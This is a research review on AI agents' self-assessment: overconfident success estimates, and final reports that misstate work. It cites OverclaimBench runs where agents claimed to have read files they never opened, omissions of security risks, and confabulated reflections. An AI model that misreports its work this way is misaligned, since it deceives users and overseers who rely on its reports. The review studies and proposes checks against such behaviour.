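| Stated chance of success | Tasks it can do | Tasks it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 2 |
| 80% | 3 | 4 |
| 70% | 1 | 4 |

If the model accepts every contract, it wins $10 and loses $10. If it accepts only the contracts it rated at 90%, it wins $6 and loses $2, a profit of $0.20 per contract offered. The only difference is how confident it must be before accepting. Its self-description is the same in both cases, with an average estimate of 81.5% when its true success rate is 50%, and an AUROC of 0.74.

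Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment. From each model's choices, Barkan and colleagues worked out how high its estimated chance of success had to be for it to accept a contract, allowing this threshold to vary with how much money the model had made so far. The models applied their thresholds quite consistently. With $1 to win and $1 to lose, a contractor who is indifferent to risk should accept any contract with an estimate above 50%. The models' thresholds were higher, so they were risk-averse, which partly made up for their overconfidence. Because many estimates were just above these higher thresholds, a small drop in the stated chance could lead to a large drop in acceptances.

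The researchers attribute the higher profits mainly to these extra refusals, because AUROC had hardly changed. That may satisfy a user who only wants an agent that avoids costly failures. But the agent's sensible refusals give little reason to believe a stated confidence of 80%.

The researchers also take the close fit between the models' estimates and decisions as support for the idea that models report their confidence reliably, which is plausible. The models showed word-action agreement because they acted as their estimates implied, but the estimates were still wrong.

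### Confidence during a task

An agent partway through a long task has a different kind of record, its work so far. In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues to fix. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command, and estimated their chance of success after each one.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less so. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early and then fell below where it had started. They quickly became confident on the tasks they went on to solve, and then slowly became confident on the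 others too. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than those without it.

The researchers had to switch off reasoning in the first two experiments because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its "prediction". We can therefore infer little from the contract results about a model that can think at length about its past failures.

### Newer models

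In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with three newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance of success from the work done a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the work | AUROC at 25%, 50% and 75% |
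|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell this time, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence had risen. The difference may come from the instructions, which asked the second copy to look for signs of confusion. Opus 4.5's average estimate went from 31 points too high to 10 points too low, a large improvement if judged by averages alone. But its AUROC fell almost to the level of guessing, because its confidence dropped about as much on the tasks it solved as on the ones it failed. Gemini's AUROC rose, but with only 22 successes, that could easily be due to chance.

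When a copy of the model reviewed the finished work, the estimates were overconfident again. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 73% chance of success. An outsider with a record of results could correct the overall level without asking the model anything more. A simple formula fitted to past outcomes reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. (Calibration error is the average gap between estimated and actual success rates across groups of similar estimates.) But the formula keeps the estimates in the same order, so they are no more useful for identifying which patches will fail.

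The most recent models revise their forecasts of their own success in the right direction. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 household tasks in a simulated home. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid something the model had achieved. Before starting, the models generally expected near-complete success. They then lowered their forecasts toward the actual result, but the forecasts were generally still too high when the task ended.

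The models had more trouble judging their progress. Late in a task, they overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points, a gap that had grown as they worked. When a model wrongly reported that a step had made progress, it also tended to become more confident in its forecast of the final result.

Both studies follow an agent through one task at a time. Neither repeats the contract experiment, so they don't show whether the newest models would learn more from a series of past failures.

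### Other ways to supply a track record

The contract results may have occurred because models are bad at extracting a success rate from a long history. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered 50 multiple-choice questions per session from 20 academic subjects, and a simulated user commented on each answer. The comments were sometimes wrong and often noncommittal. The model then estimated its accuracy in each subject.

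Given its exact accuracy figures, every model repeated them perfectly. Given the history of questions and comments, 15 of the 18 estimated their accuracy *worse* than they had with no history at all. The average error rose from about 25 percentage points to 33. (Both figures look worse than they should, because a session had only two or three questions per subject, and a score on two questions says little about ability.)

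Much of the difference came from the quality of the feedback. In a controlled version with about 400 questions and a correct verdict on every answer, GPT-5.5's average error was one point. When the researchers reversed 30% of the verdicts, the error rose to 28 points. Simply counting the verdicts would produce an error of about that size, since a model that is right 95% of the time would appear to be right only 68% of the time (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.68).

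So a recent model can summarize a complete and correct record. The older models in the contract experiment also had correct verdicts, at least for the work they accepted, but their estimates stayed too high. This suggests that they had more trouble applying the record to the next task than reading it, although nobody has tested the same models on both.

A record of past successes and failures is hard to apply even when its numbers are good. Yin and colleagues used accuracy on four questions per subject to predict accuracy on the next four. Separate figures for each subject predicted better than a single overall average in only two of six setups. Blandfort and Pawar's measured rates helped on some tests and not on others.

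*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tried to make the lesson more vivid. Models played 50 rounds of a quiz, stating their confidence in each answer and receiving a score. The scoring rule gave the highest expected score for honest confidence and severely penalized confident errors. At 99% confidence, a correct answer earned 60 points and a wrong one lost 187. The researchers then put the full record of the game in the context before new questions on other subjects.

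Across four models, the record alone reduced calibration error from 0.31 to 0.28. Asking the models to reason step by step, with no record, reduced it to 0.17, partly because they got more answers right. Combining the two reduced it to 0.13. With the record alone, AUROC rose for the two weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. The record therefore brought the models' confidence slightly closer to their accuracy, but had no consistent effect on how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

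People seem to correct their estimates of their own ability better than chatbots do. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that Cash and colleagues found chatbots had difficulty adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had performed, while the human participants did not. The chatbots in that study are now old.

Information about the task, like information about past results, can make a model's estimate of its own ability more accurate. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents on long, specialized tasks overestimated their own scores on average, and the error shrank when they received more information about the task.

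Training an agent on its outcomes had a stronger effect. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent that stated its confidence at every step of a text-based household game and was rewarded when that confidence matched the outcome of the whole attempt. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, AUROC improved at early steps, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. From its first step, the trained agent could recognize which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Much of what it learned was therefore which tasks are hard for it, and an outside reader could learn much the same from a log of its results.

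### Committing to a forecast in advance

In the contract experiment, each model's context contained its old estimates and the results, but nothing required the model to compare them. *CALIMEM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires this comparison of an agent that selects training data for other models. In each round, the agent chooses a subset of the available data, trains a model on it and sees the resulting score. Its persistent memory holds past results and the conclusions it has drawn from them.

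Before each round, the agent must write down the score it expects, its reasons, and a result that would count against those reasons. It can't change this forecast later. After the training run, it subtracts the expected score from the actual score and uses the difference to revise its conclusions. This is meant to keep it from drawing a sweeping rule from one failed trial.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 only the memory, only the forecasts, or both, to see which part mattered. The table shows how much the best score changed compared with an agent that had neither.

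| Version | Predicting the effects of protein variants | Combining batches of single-cell data |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | +0.44 points | +1.71 points |
| Forecasts only | −0.09 points | +0.54 points |
| Both | +0.98 points | +3.36 points |

Forecasting roughly doubled the benefit of memory for an agent that kept lasting conclusions it could revise, but had little effect on an agent that kept none. Each score comes from a single training run, so the half-point differences are somewhat uncertain.

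These task-performance numbers show that the agent found better training data, but not whether it would describe its own abilities more accurately. Its forecasts were about how a different model would respond to a set of data, so they weren't really self-descriptions.

The researchers did check whether the memory was informative. They froze it partway through a run and gave it to a fresh agent, which predicted the scores of later rounds. Its predictions were more accurate when the memory covered more of the run, so the memory contained knowledge about the task that an agent new to the run could use. To test self-description, researchers would have to ask the agent about itself, such as how many of its next ten proposals will beat its best score so far, and check whether its answers become more accurate with experience.

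## Does an agent with the full record of its work in view report that work accurately?

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes the user a final report on what it changed, tested and found. The commands it ran and their results are normally still in its context, so no system had to store the facts, summarize them or choose which ones to retrieve. The agent also has nothing to predict, because the work is done. If the report is still false, better storage would not have prevented it.

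### Reading some files and reporting on all of them

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested such reports with OverclaimBench, five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. A final report is an overclaim if the agent claims in it to have done work that its own record shows it did not do, regardless of whether the agent meant to mislead anyone or wrote a good brief.

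| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Security review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Vetting of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Planning a software team's next round of work | 519 | 3 |

The tasks were long but feasible. All the tools worked, and even the largest collection took up 76% of the smallest context window among the commercial models. The prompt asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review, so an agent that didn't mention unread files left out something the user had asked for.

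The researchers tested twelve models. Eight were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, each running in its maker's own software, and four were models with downloadable weights. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. That left 1,140 runs, 40 from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 100 from each of the other eleven models.

Software used the transcript to identify which files an agent had touched. A file counted as touched if a tool result had shown at least one line that appeared in no other file. Seeing the file's name in a directory listing wasn't enough. The rule is lenient, since one such line from a long proof was sufficient. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs but saw only 57% of their lines. It reported reading them all, and the benchmark counted the review as complete.

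Claude Opus 4.8 judged each run that missed at least one file. It compared the agent's report with the list of touched and untouched files and decided whether the report admitted the gap, left it out or claimed full coverage. The researchers had it judge every incomplete run eight more times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but comparing a report with a list is fairly simple. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed full coverage or only left out the gap, and the report is misleading in either case.

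### How often the reports misled

Agents touched every file in 366 of the 1,140 runs and missed at least one in the other 774. Of those 774 reports, 152 admitted the gap, 213 left it out and 409 claimed full coverage. The misleading share is therefore

(213 + 409) / 774 = 80.4%

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed full coverage | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
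| All twelve | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

A user can't tell from the report which runs were incomplete, so the share of full-coverage claims that were false also matters. On these tasks, 409 incomplete runs claimed full coverage and at most 366 complete runs did, so at least 53% of the claims (409 of 775) were false.

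The models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but didn't mention the gap in 54. A test that counted only false statements would have ranked it as the most honest. Claude Opus 5 always mentioned the gap, either to admit it or to deny it.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Across the benchmark, agents that had seen less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had seen nearly all of it, so the agents making false claims weren't just rounding up from a nearly complete review. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

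The 80.4% isn't an estimate for everyday work. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Delegation and missed defects

Some agents can give part of a job to other agents, called subagents, which do the work and send back their findings. In a second experiment, six Claude and GPT models did 600 runs where they had to use subagents and 600 where they were not allowed to.

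| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete runs | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports | 276 | 183 |
| Misleading share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation helped agents complete more reviews, which reduced the number of misleading reports by a third. When a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading more often than without delegation. This doesn't show that delegation makes an agent less honest, because the two rates come from different sets of runs. Delegation may have mostly helped careful agents finish reviews when they would otherwise have admitted a gap.

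A main agent that delegates also receives only what its subagents send back, so its context may not contain the full record of what they read. Delegation can't explain the main result, because in the first experiment Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the three GPT models never delegated and still produced misleading reports in most of their incomplete runs.

Agents that touched every file missed 32% of the planted defects, while agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), so the false claim itself wasn't the cause. The difference was whether agents had read the relevant code. They reported 83% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 2% when they hadn't. But a false claim of full coverage could still harm users, who would know to look further if the agent had admitted the gap.

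An agent can also misreport something it has read. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to check a single proof that contained a faulty step. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step in corrected form without mentioning the change. These reports also said that every step had a justification, when the faulty one had none. The researchers suggest that the model recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text, though they offer this only as an interpretation.

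### What reports from ordinary work leave out

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied coding agents' reports on ordinary programming work. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions that developers recorded while working with coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the software that runs it records the log.

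To compare the three, the researchers translated each into a sequence of action types, such as read, write and execute. Suppose an agent plans to read the settings, edit a program and run the tests. It then makes ten tool calls, all of them reading or editing, and never runs the tests. Its report is "I edited the program and ran the tests." (The session is invented.)

| Text or log | Sequence |
|---|---|
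| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, read, write, read, write, read, read, write, read, write |
| Report | write, execute |

Divergence is how far the agent departed from its plan. The log contains two of the three planned steps in the planned order:

divergence = 1 − 2/3 = 0.33

Omission is the share of logged actions that the report never refers to. Each claim can match at most one action. Here the claim about editing matches one of the ten, and the claim about testing matches none:

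omission = 1 − 1/10 = 0.90

Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. Both of the report's steps appear in the plan in the right order, but only one of them appears in the log:

repair = 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.50

In the real sessions, the reports left out 90.6% of the agent's actions on average. When another model tried to reconstruct the mix of actions from the report alone, it scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Reports were 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

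The omission score mostly measures brevity, so the figure of one action in eleven is less alarming than it sounds. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, which can cover at most 7% of the actions if each claim matches one. Users often want a brief report, and nobody needs one that lists every file search.

A brief report is misleading if it leaves out something the user needs to judge the rest of it. In one OverclaimBench run, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but the report didn't mention that the agent had never opened 85 of them. A reader can find a false statement by checking the report against the log, but identifying a misleading omission also requires deciding what the user needed to know. In some cases that decision is easy. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*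 (2026) describes 62 runs in which an agent set off hidden code planted in its workspace. Agents expressed awareness of a security risk in 74% of these runs but mentioned the issue in only 21% of their final reports.

### Do reports drift back toward the plan?

Reports generally didn't resemble the plan more than the log, as median repair, which measures this difference, was zero. When agents kept to their plans, their reports matched the log at least as well as the plan. But repair rose with divergence (a correlation of 0.55), so the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports tended to resemble what they had intended to do.

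Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order. Any sequence the report shares with the plan is then also in the log, so repair can't be positive, whatever the agent wrote. As divergence rises, positive values become possible but aren't guaranteed, and they were common in the most divergent sessions. The relationship also remained after Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accounted for the lengths of the plan, log and report. Pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session would show how much of the correlation comes from the formulas alone.

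Drift toward the plan doesn't necessarily make a report false, because the measure of drift compares only sequences of action types. To find false statements, the researchers had a model check whether the log supported each claim, then had a human coder check 99 of its verdicts. The model had accepted 67% of these claims as supported, while the coder accepted 36%. Agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's overall finding that 35% of claims lacked support.

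In one hand-checked case of an unsupported claim, an agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files for text. In another, an agent reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no push command.

### How many ordinary reports contain a false claim?

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had people check 435 reports sampled from the same collection, which avoided the problem of an unreliable automated checker. One researcher compared each report with the agent's record, and a second verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

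This figure covers more than misreported actions. The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 13 were wrong about whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. The largest group, 69%, overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent tested a plugin's startup using a stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, which the test hadn't established. The plugin hung when the user tried it.

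The usual problem in ordinary sessions therefore seems to be that agents draw too strong a conclusion from work they really did. OverclaimBench, by contrast, found agents claiming work they hadn't done. Both findings can be true, partly because users can easily notice that a plugin hangs but may never learn that an agent skipped a file. Cases that users challenged will therefore underrepresent false claims of having read files.

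An agent can reach the right verdict and still misreport the evidence. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gave agents receipts recording what had been executed. All 122 verdicts they delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts.

Reports that admit failure appear to be more trustworthy than those that claim success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but it had never run that version. None of the 21 reports admitting partial completion or failure contradicted the record. The numbers are small, but they suggest that users should focus their checking on claims of success.

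### Why would an agent misreport a record it can see?

An agent might lose track of what it has done, since working out which of 240 files it has opened means tallying across many tool results. Claude Sonnet models also grew more confident as they worked, even on tasks they went on to fail. But recent models can keep such a tally, as GPT-5.5 did when Yin and colleagues gave it a correct record of its answers. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, listed how many came from each folder, and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. The transcript confirmed this, so an agent that looked for the facts could find them, at least in that run.

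Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of success. If a grader sees only the report, an agent that claims to have read everything may score higher than one that admits a gap. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Alternatively, training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer, more tedious tasks. OverclaimBench can't test either explanation, because the researchers didn't train any models.

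OpenAI has tried to correct the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models were released later, and 94% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The training may still have helped with impossible tasks, but those differ from a feasible review that an agent leaves unfinished.

The drift found in real sessions may occur because the agent builds its summary around its plan, which is short, orderly and already in words, rather than around the long, messy log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not establish the cause. One could test this explanation by removing the plan from the context before the agent writes its report and checking whether the drift disappears.

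Asking an agent to be honest may not be enough to make its report accurate. In *Trilemma* (2026), 28 of 100 agents made false claims when their instructions included a paragraph asking for honesty, compared with 30 of 100 without it. Those agents also had a secret to keep, so the paragraph might have a larger effect in a plain file review, where nothing conflicts with it.

Asking an agent to review its record has worked better. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognize likely false completion reports from the internal activity of three small models. When the detector raised an alarm, the system prompted the agent to review what it had done and correct its account. This reduced false completion reports by 41% on average.

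The detector's success doesn't show that the models knew their reports were false. All the false reports in its training data came from tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so it may have partly learned to recognize failed tasks.

### Handing an agent its prediction and its actions

*Towards Human-Like Interaction* (Lan, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to compare its predicted action with its actual one. The agent read about a social situation and predicted what it would do. It then received more information in stages and made a decision. Finally, it received both its prediction and the record of its action, and had to identify what had changed and why.

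The agent did well on the ten sequences that Lan checked most carefully, which were about an unexpected dinner invitation. In seven, the agent had predicted that it would decline, then attended after learning that the dinner might be useful professionally. It recognized the reversal all seven times and described the other three sequences correctly. But an agent that recognizes only 65% of its reversals would still recognize all seven about 5% of the time.

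The results of the full experiment are less clear. Of 108 sequences, 83 were complete. The agent averaged 2.9 out of 3 for recognizing discrepancies and nearly 3 out of 3 for being faithful to the record. Its main choice changed in 13 sequences, but it described its behavior as changed in only two of them, partly consistent in eight, and consistent in three. Lan explains that these labels refer to the agent's guiding principles, which can stay the same when its choice changes. The distinction is reasonable, but a user who read only the label would often have missed the change. Lan also found two factual errors that the agent made with the record in view, one of which was confusing a private message with a public reply.

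The experiment, which Lan calls E04, had no group of agents that answered without the record, so it can't show how much the record helped. The task was also much easier than reporting on a long review, since the agent only had to compare two short texts and knew to look for differences. A closer test would give OverclaimBench agents, just before they write their reports, a list of the files they hadn't opened. If the share of misleading reports fell sharply, the main problem would be that agents don't consult their records, but if it stayed near 80%, the problem would be what they choose to report.

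### Linking each claim to a logged action

An agent's report becomes easier to trust when each claim points to the log entry that supports it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a system that arranges a session as a graph, with links from claims to the actions, files and checks behind them. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which the system rejects any claim about the execution record that doesn't cite a specific event or tool call. Software then checks simple facts, such as whether the agent called a tool, whether a file exists or in what order events happened. A separate model call checks claims that need interpretation, using only the claim and the cited evidence.

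Three of the false or unsupported claims described above show what such checks could catch.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read all 240 proofs | Text from all 240 in tool results | Text from one |
| All tests pass | A passing test run after the last edit | Text searches of the test files |
| The plugin should start normally | A successful start with the real program | A passing test with a stand-in |

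Software could reject the claim about the proofs by counting, and the claim about the tests by looking for a test run. The plugin claim is harder to check because it could cite a real, successful test, and someone would still have to notice that the test doesn't prove the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, also distinguishes between citing a source and being supported by it. Agents can also get the links between claims and evidence wrong. *TRACER* (2026) lists references to tool calls that don't exist and citations of evidence the model didn't use.

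A separate model with access to the record can find most of the false claims in an agent's report. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each with the record. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers just asked the same model whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Both methods used the same record, so the difference came from how the model checked the report. Catching these errors early matters more when an agent stores its reports for later sessions.

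Checking each claim in a report doesn't catch what the report leaves out. An agent could pass every check by claiming very little, and Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage this. They propose scores that also penalize leaving out real progress, but they haven't tested whether training on such scores makes reports more accurate. For coverage, a simpler remedy is to have software report it instead of the agent. Software that already records every tool call could print "opened 136 of 221 files" at the top of the report.

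## Does reflecting on experience make an agent's account of itself truer?

A false final report misleads whoever reads it, and if the agent also stores the false account as a lesson, it can mislead the agent in every later attempt. In many agent designs, after a failure, the agent writes down what went wrong and reads this explanation before trying again. The explanation is a self-description, because it states what the agent did and why it failed. Researchers have mostly judged these explanations by whether the agent did better afterwards, which doesn't show whether the explanations were true.

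### The reflection loop

Two systems from 2023 established the design for agents that reflect on their experience. The first, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), gave an agent repeated attempts at the same task.

1. The agent attempts the task, and the software logs its actions and their results.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. It can be a set of tests, a fixed rule or another call to a language model.
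3. If the attempt failed, a model reads the log and the verdict, then writes a short explanation with advice for next time.
4. The system stores this reflection, usually keeping only the latest one to three.
5. The task starts over, and the agent reads the stored reflections before it acts.

The model's weights never change, so whatever the agent learns has to pass through the text it wrote.

The simulated characters in *Generative Agents* reflected two or three times a day, but they received no feedback that could expose a wrong conclusion. When 100 people ranked the characters' interview answers by believability, answers from characters that could reflect ranked higher than answers from those that couldn't. The raters could read each character's memories, so they may have penalized obvious inventions, but they weren't asked to judge accuracy. Some answers contained embellishments. A character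 named Isabella correctly recalled that a neighbor was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed.

### A lesson can help without being true

Shinn and colleagues published an example in which a wrong diagnosis preceded a success. The task, from a text-based household game called ALFWorld, was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there.

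In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first and the mug second, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went to desk 1, took the mug first, then turned on the lamp and succeeded. The order it had blamed for its failure made no difference. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, which the agent could have copied from the log.

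An agent may also succeed simply because it gets another try. Shinn and colleagues controlled for this by letting a second group of agents retry without reflections. That group stopped improving after about six attempts, while the reflecting agents went on to solve 130 of 134 household tasks.

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on two sets of web tasks. Both conditions started from the same first attempt. If it failed, the agent had up to five more, either with its reflections or with no memory of earlier failures.

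| Model | Small web tasks: no memory | Small web tasks: reflections | Online shopping: no memory | Online shopping: reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Reflections helped two models and seem to have hurt the third. Bai and colleagues also reran the household game with GPT-4o-mini, varying how often the agent saw its reflections. It solved 76.1% of the tasks within six attempts when it always saw them and 74.6% when it never did. The best result, 81.3%, came from hiding them a quarter of the time. The agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 tasks that the agent without them missed, but failed 13 that the other solved. Some of these differences are chance, since two runs of the same agent also differ. But a reflection can also commit an agent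 to one explanation of its failure when it would otherwise have tried something else.

Even a large improvement in results is weak evidence that an agent's lessons are true. In *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?*, Tan, Tsang and Qian had two Qwen models search for new materials over repeated campaigns. Reflection added 4.6 and 6.5 new stable materials per campaign, but the agents also searched a narrower range of compositions. An agent might do well by returning to a promising family of materials while being wrong about why it is promising.

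Accurate diagnoses seem to help agents avoid repeating a failure. *BenchTrace* (2026) scores an agent's reflection on whether it detects the failure, locates the step where it happened and identifies the cause. Agents whose reflections were right on all three avoided the same failure significantly more often. Nearly all agents detected the failure, so detection alone didn't predict whether they would avoid it later. Agents that located the right step but not the cause avoided the failure less often, perhaps because they then changed that step in the wrong way.

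### Fourteen lessons about a tomato

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined agents' written reflections in logs published with Reflexion. In these logs, a GPT-3.5 agent had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks. On 50 of these tasks, the agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection.

The researchers first measured how often the agent repeated itself:

repetition rate = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one / all reflections after the first

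If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four nearly copy earlier ones, the rate is 0.75. Dixit and colleagues called a memory "frozen" when the rate was at least 0.5, as it was for 16 of the 50 tasks.

The repetition rate measures stability, so a correct lesson that the agent keeps repeating would score as high as a false one. The researchers therefore also checked whether each reflection named the task's object. In the 16 frozen memories, none of the 121 reflections did. In one case, the task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

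Dixit and colleagues call this "memory confabulation", after the psychological term for sincerely mistaking an invented memory for a real one. As they partly acknowledge, their check can err in both directions. It can fail a useful reflection, such as "The lamp is on desk 1", for not mentioning the mug, and it can pass one that names the mug but blames the wrong action. But it is hard to defend 14 reflections about a tomato as useful lessons.

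### Was the memory doing harm?

Frozen memories occurred alongside many failed attempts, but this could be because hard tasks produce more failures and so more chances to repeat a reflection. To find out whether the reflections caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and erased the agent's memory before every attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts with memory now took one each. The agent failed the other 14 in all ten attempts. They concluded that memory was harmful in two cases and that the other 14 tasks were too hard for the model anyway.

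The two cases are weaker evidence than they look. An agent has no reflections on its first attempt under either method, so memory can't explain why the first attempt failed in the original run and succeeded in the rerun. It could explain why the original agent then kept failing, if nothing else about the setup had changed.

The figures for the other 14 tasks are inconsistent. The paper reports that the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but its task-by-task figures show ten or fewer attempts for 12 of them. If those figures are right, the agent had solved ten of the "too hard" tasks with its reflections and then failed them without. Memory would then have helped more often than it hurt. A mix-up between logs and task labels could explain both the odd counts and the missing objects, and comparing the instruction inside each log with its label would show whether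 this happened.

The researchers also tried to repair the reflections. They used software to search the log for actions that had no effect and actions the agent kept repeating, instead of asking the agent what had gone wrong. They then gave the model this list with the task instruction and asked it to explain each failure. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from 0% to 86% (134 of 156), and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, including the two it could solve without memory.

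The jump to 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because the new prompt restated the task and told the model to name the exact objects. GPT-4o-mini, a somewhat newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without that help, using the ordinary Reflexion method, but it solved only two of the 16 tasks. Mistaking a mug for a tomato may therefore have been a weakness of GPT-3.5, but even an agent that identifies the right object is still a long way from knowing why it failed.

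### Do current agents diagnose their failures better?

Current agents gain much more from remembering their failures, though they still often misdiagnose them. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models control a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks, each with a hidden trap that defeats the obvious approach. In one task, the agent is supposed to put cubes into a box, but a transparent lid covers it. Repeating the same plan won't work, so an agent has to find out what is wrong.

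On tasks that restarted after a failure, GPT-6 Astra succeeded within three attempts 86% of the time if it kept its history and 62% if a fresh agent made each retry. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 79% and 58%. Across paired runs on tasks with a single trap, 20% of cases were solved only with history and 1% only without it. These results favor memory much more than those of the earlier studies. But the history included the agent's full record of actions, images and verdicts as well as its own explanations, so the explanations may account for only part of the improvement.

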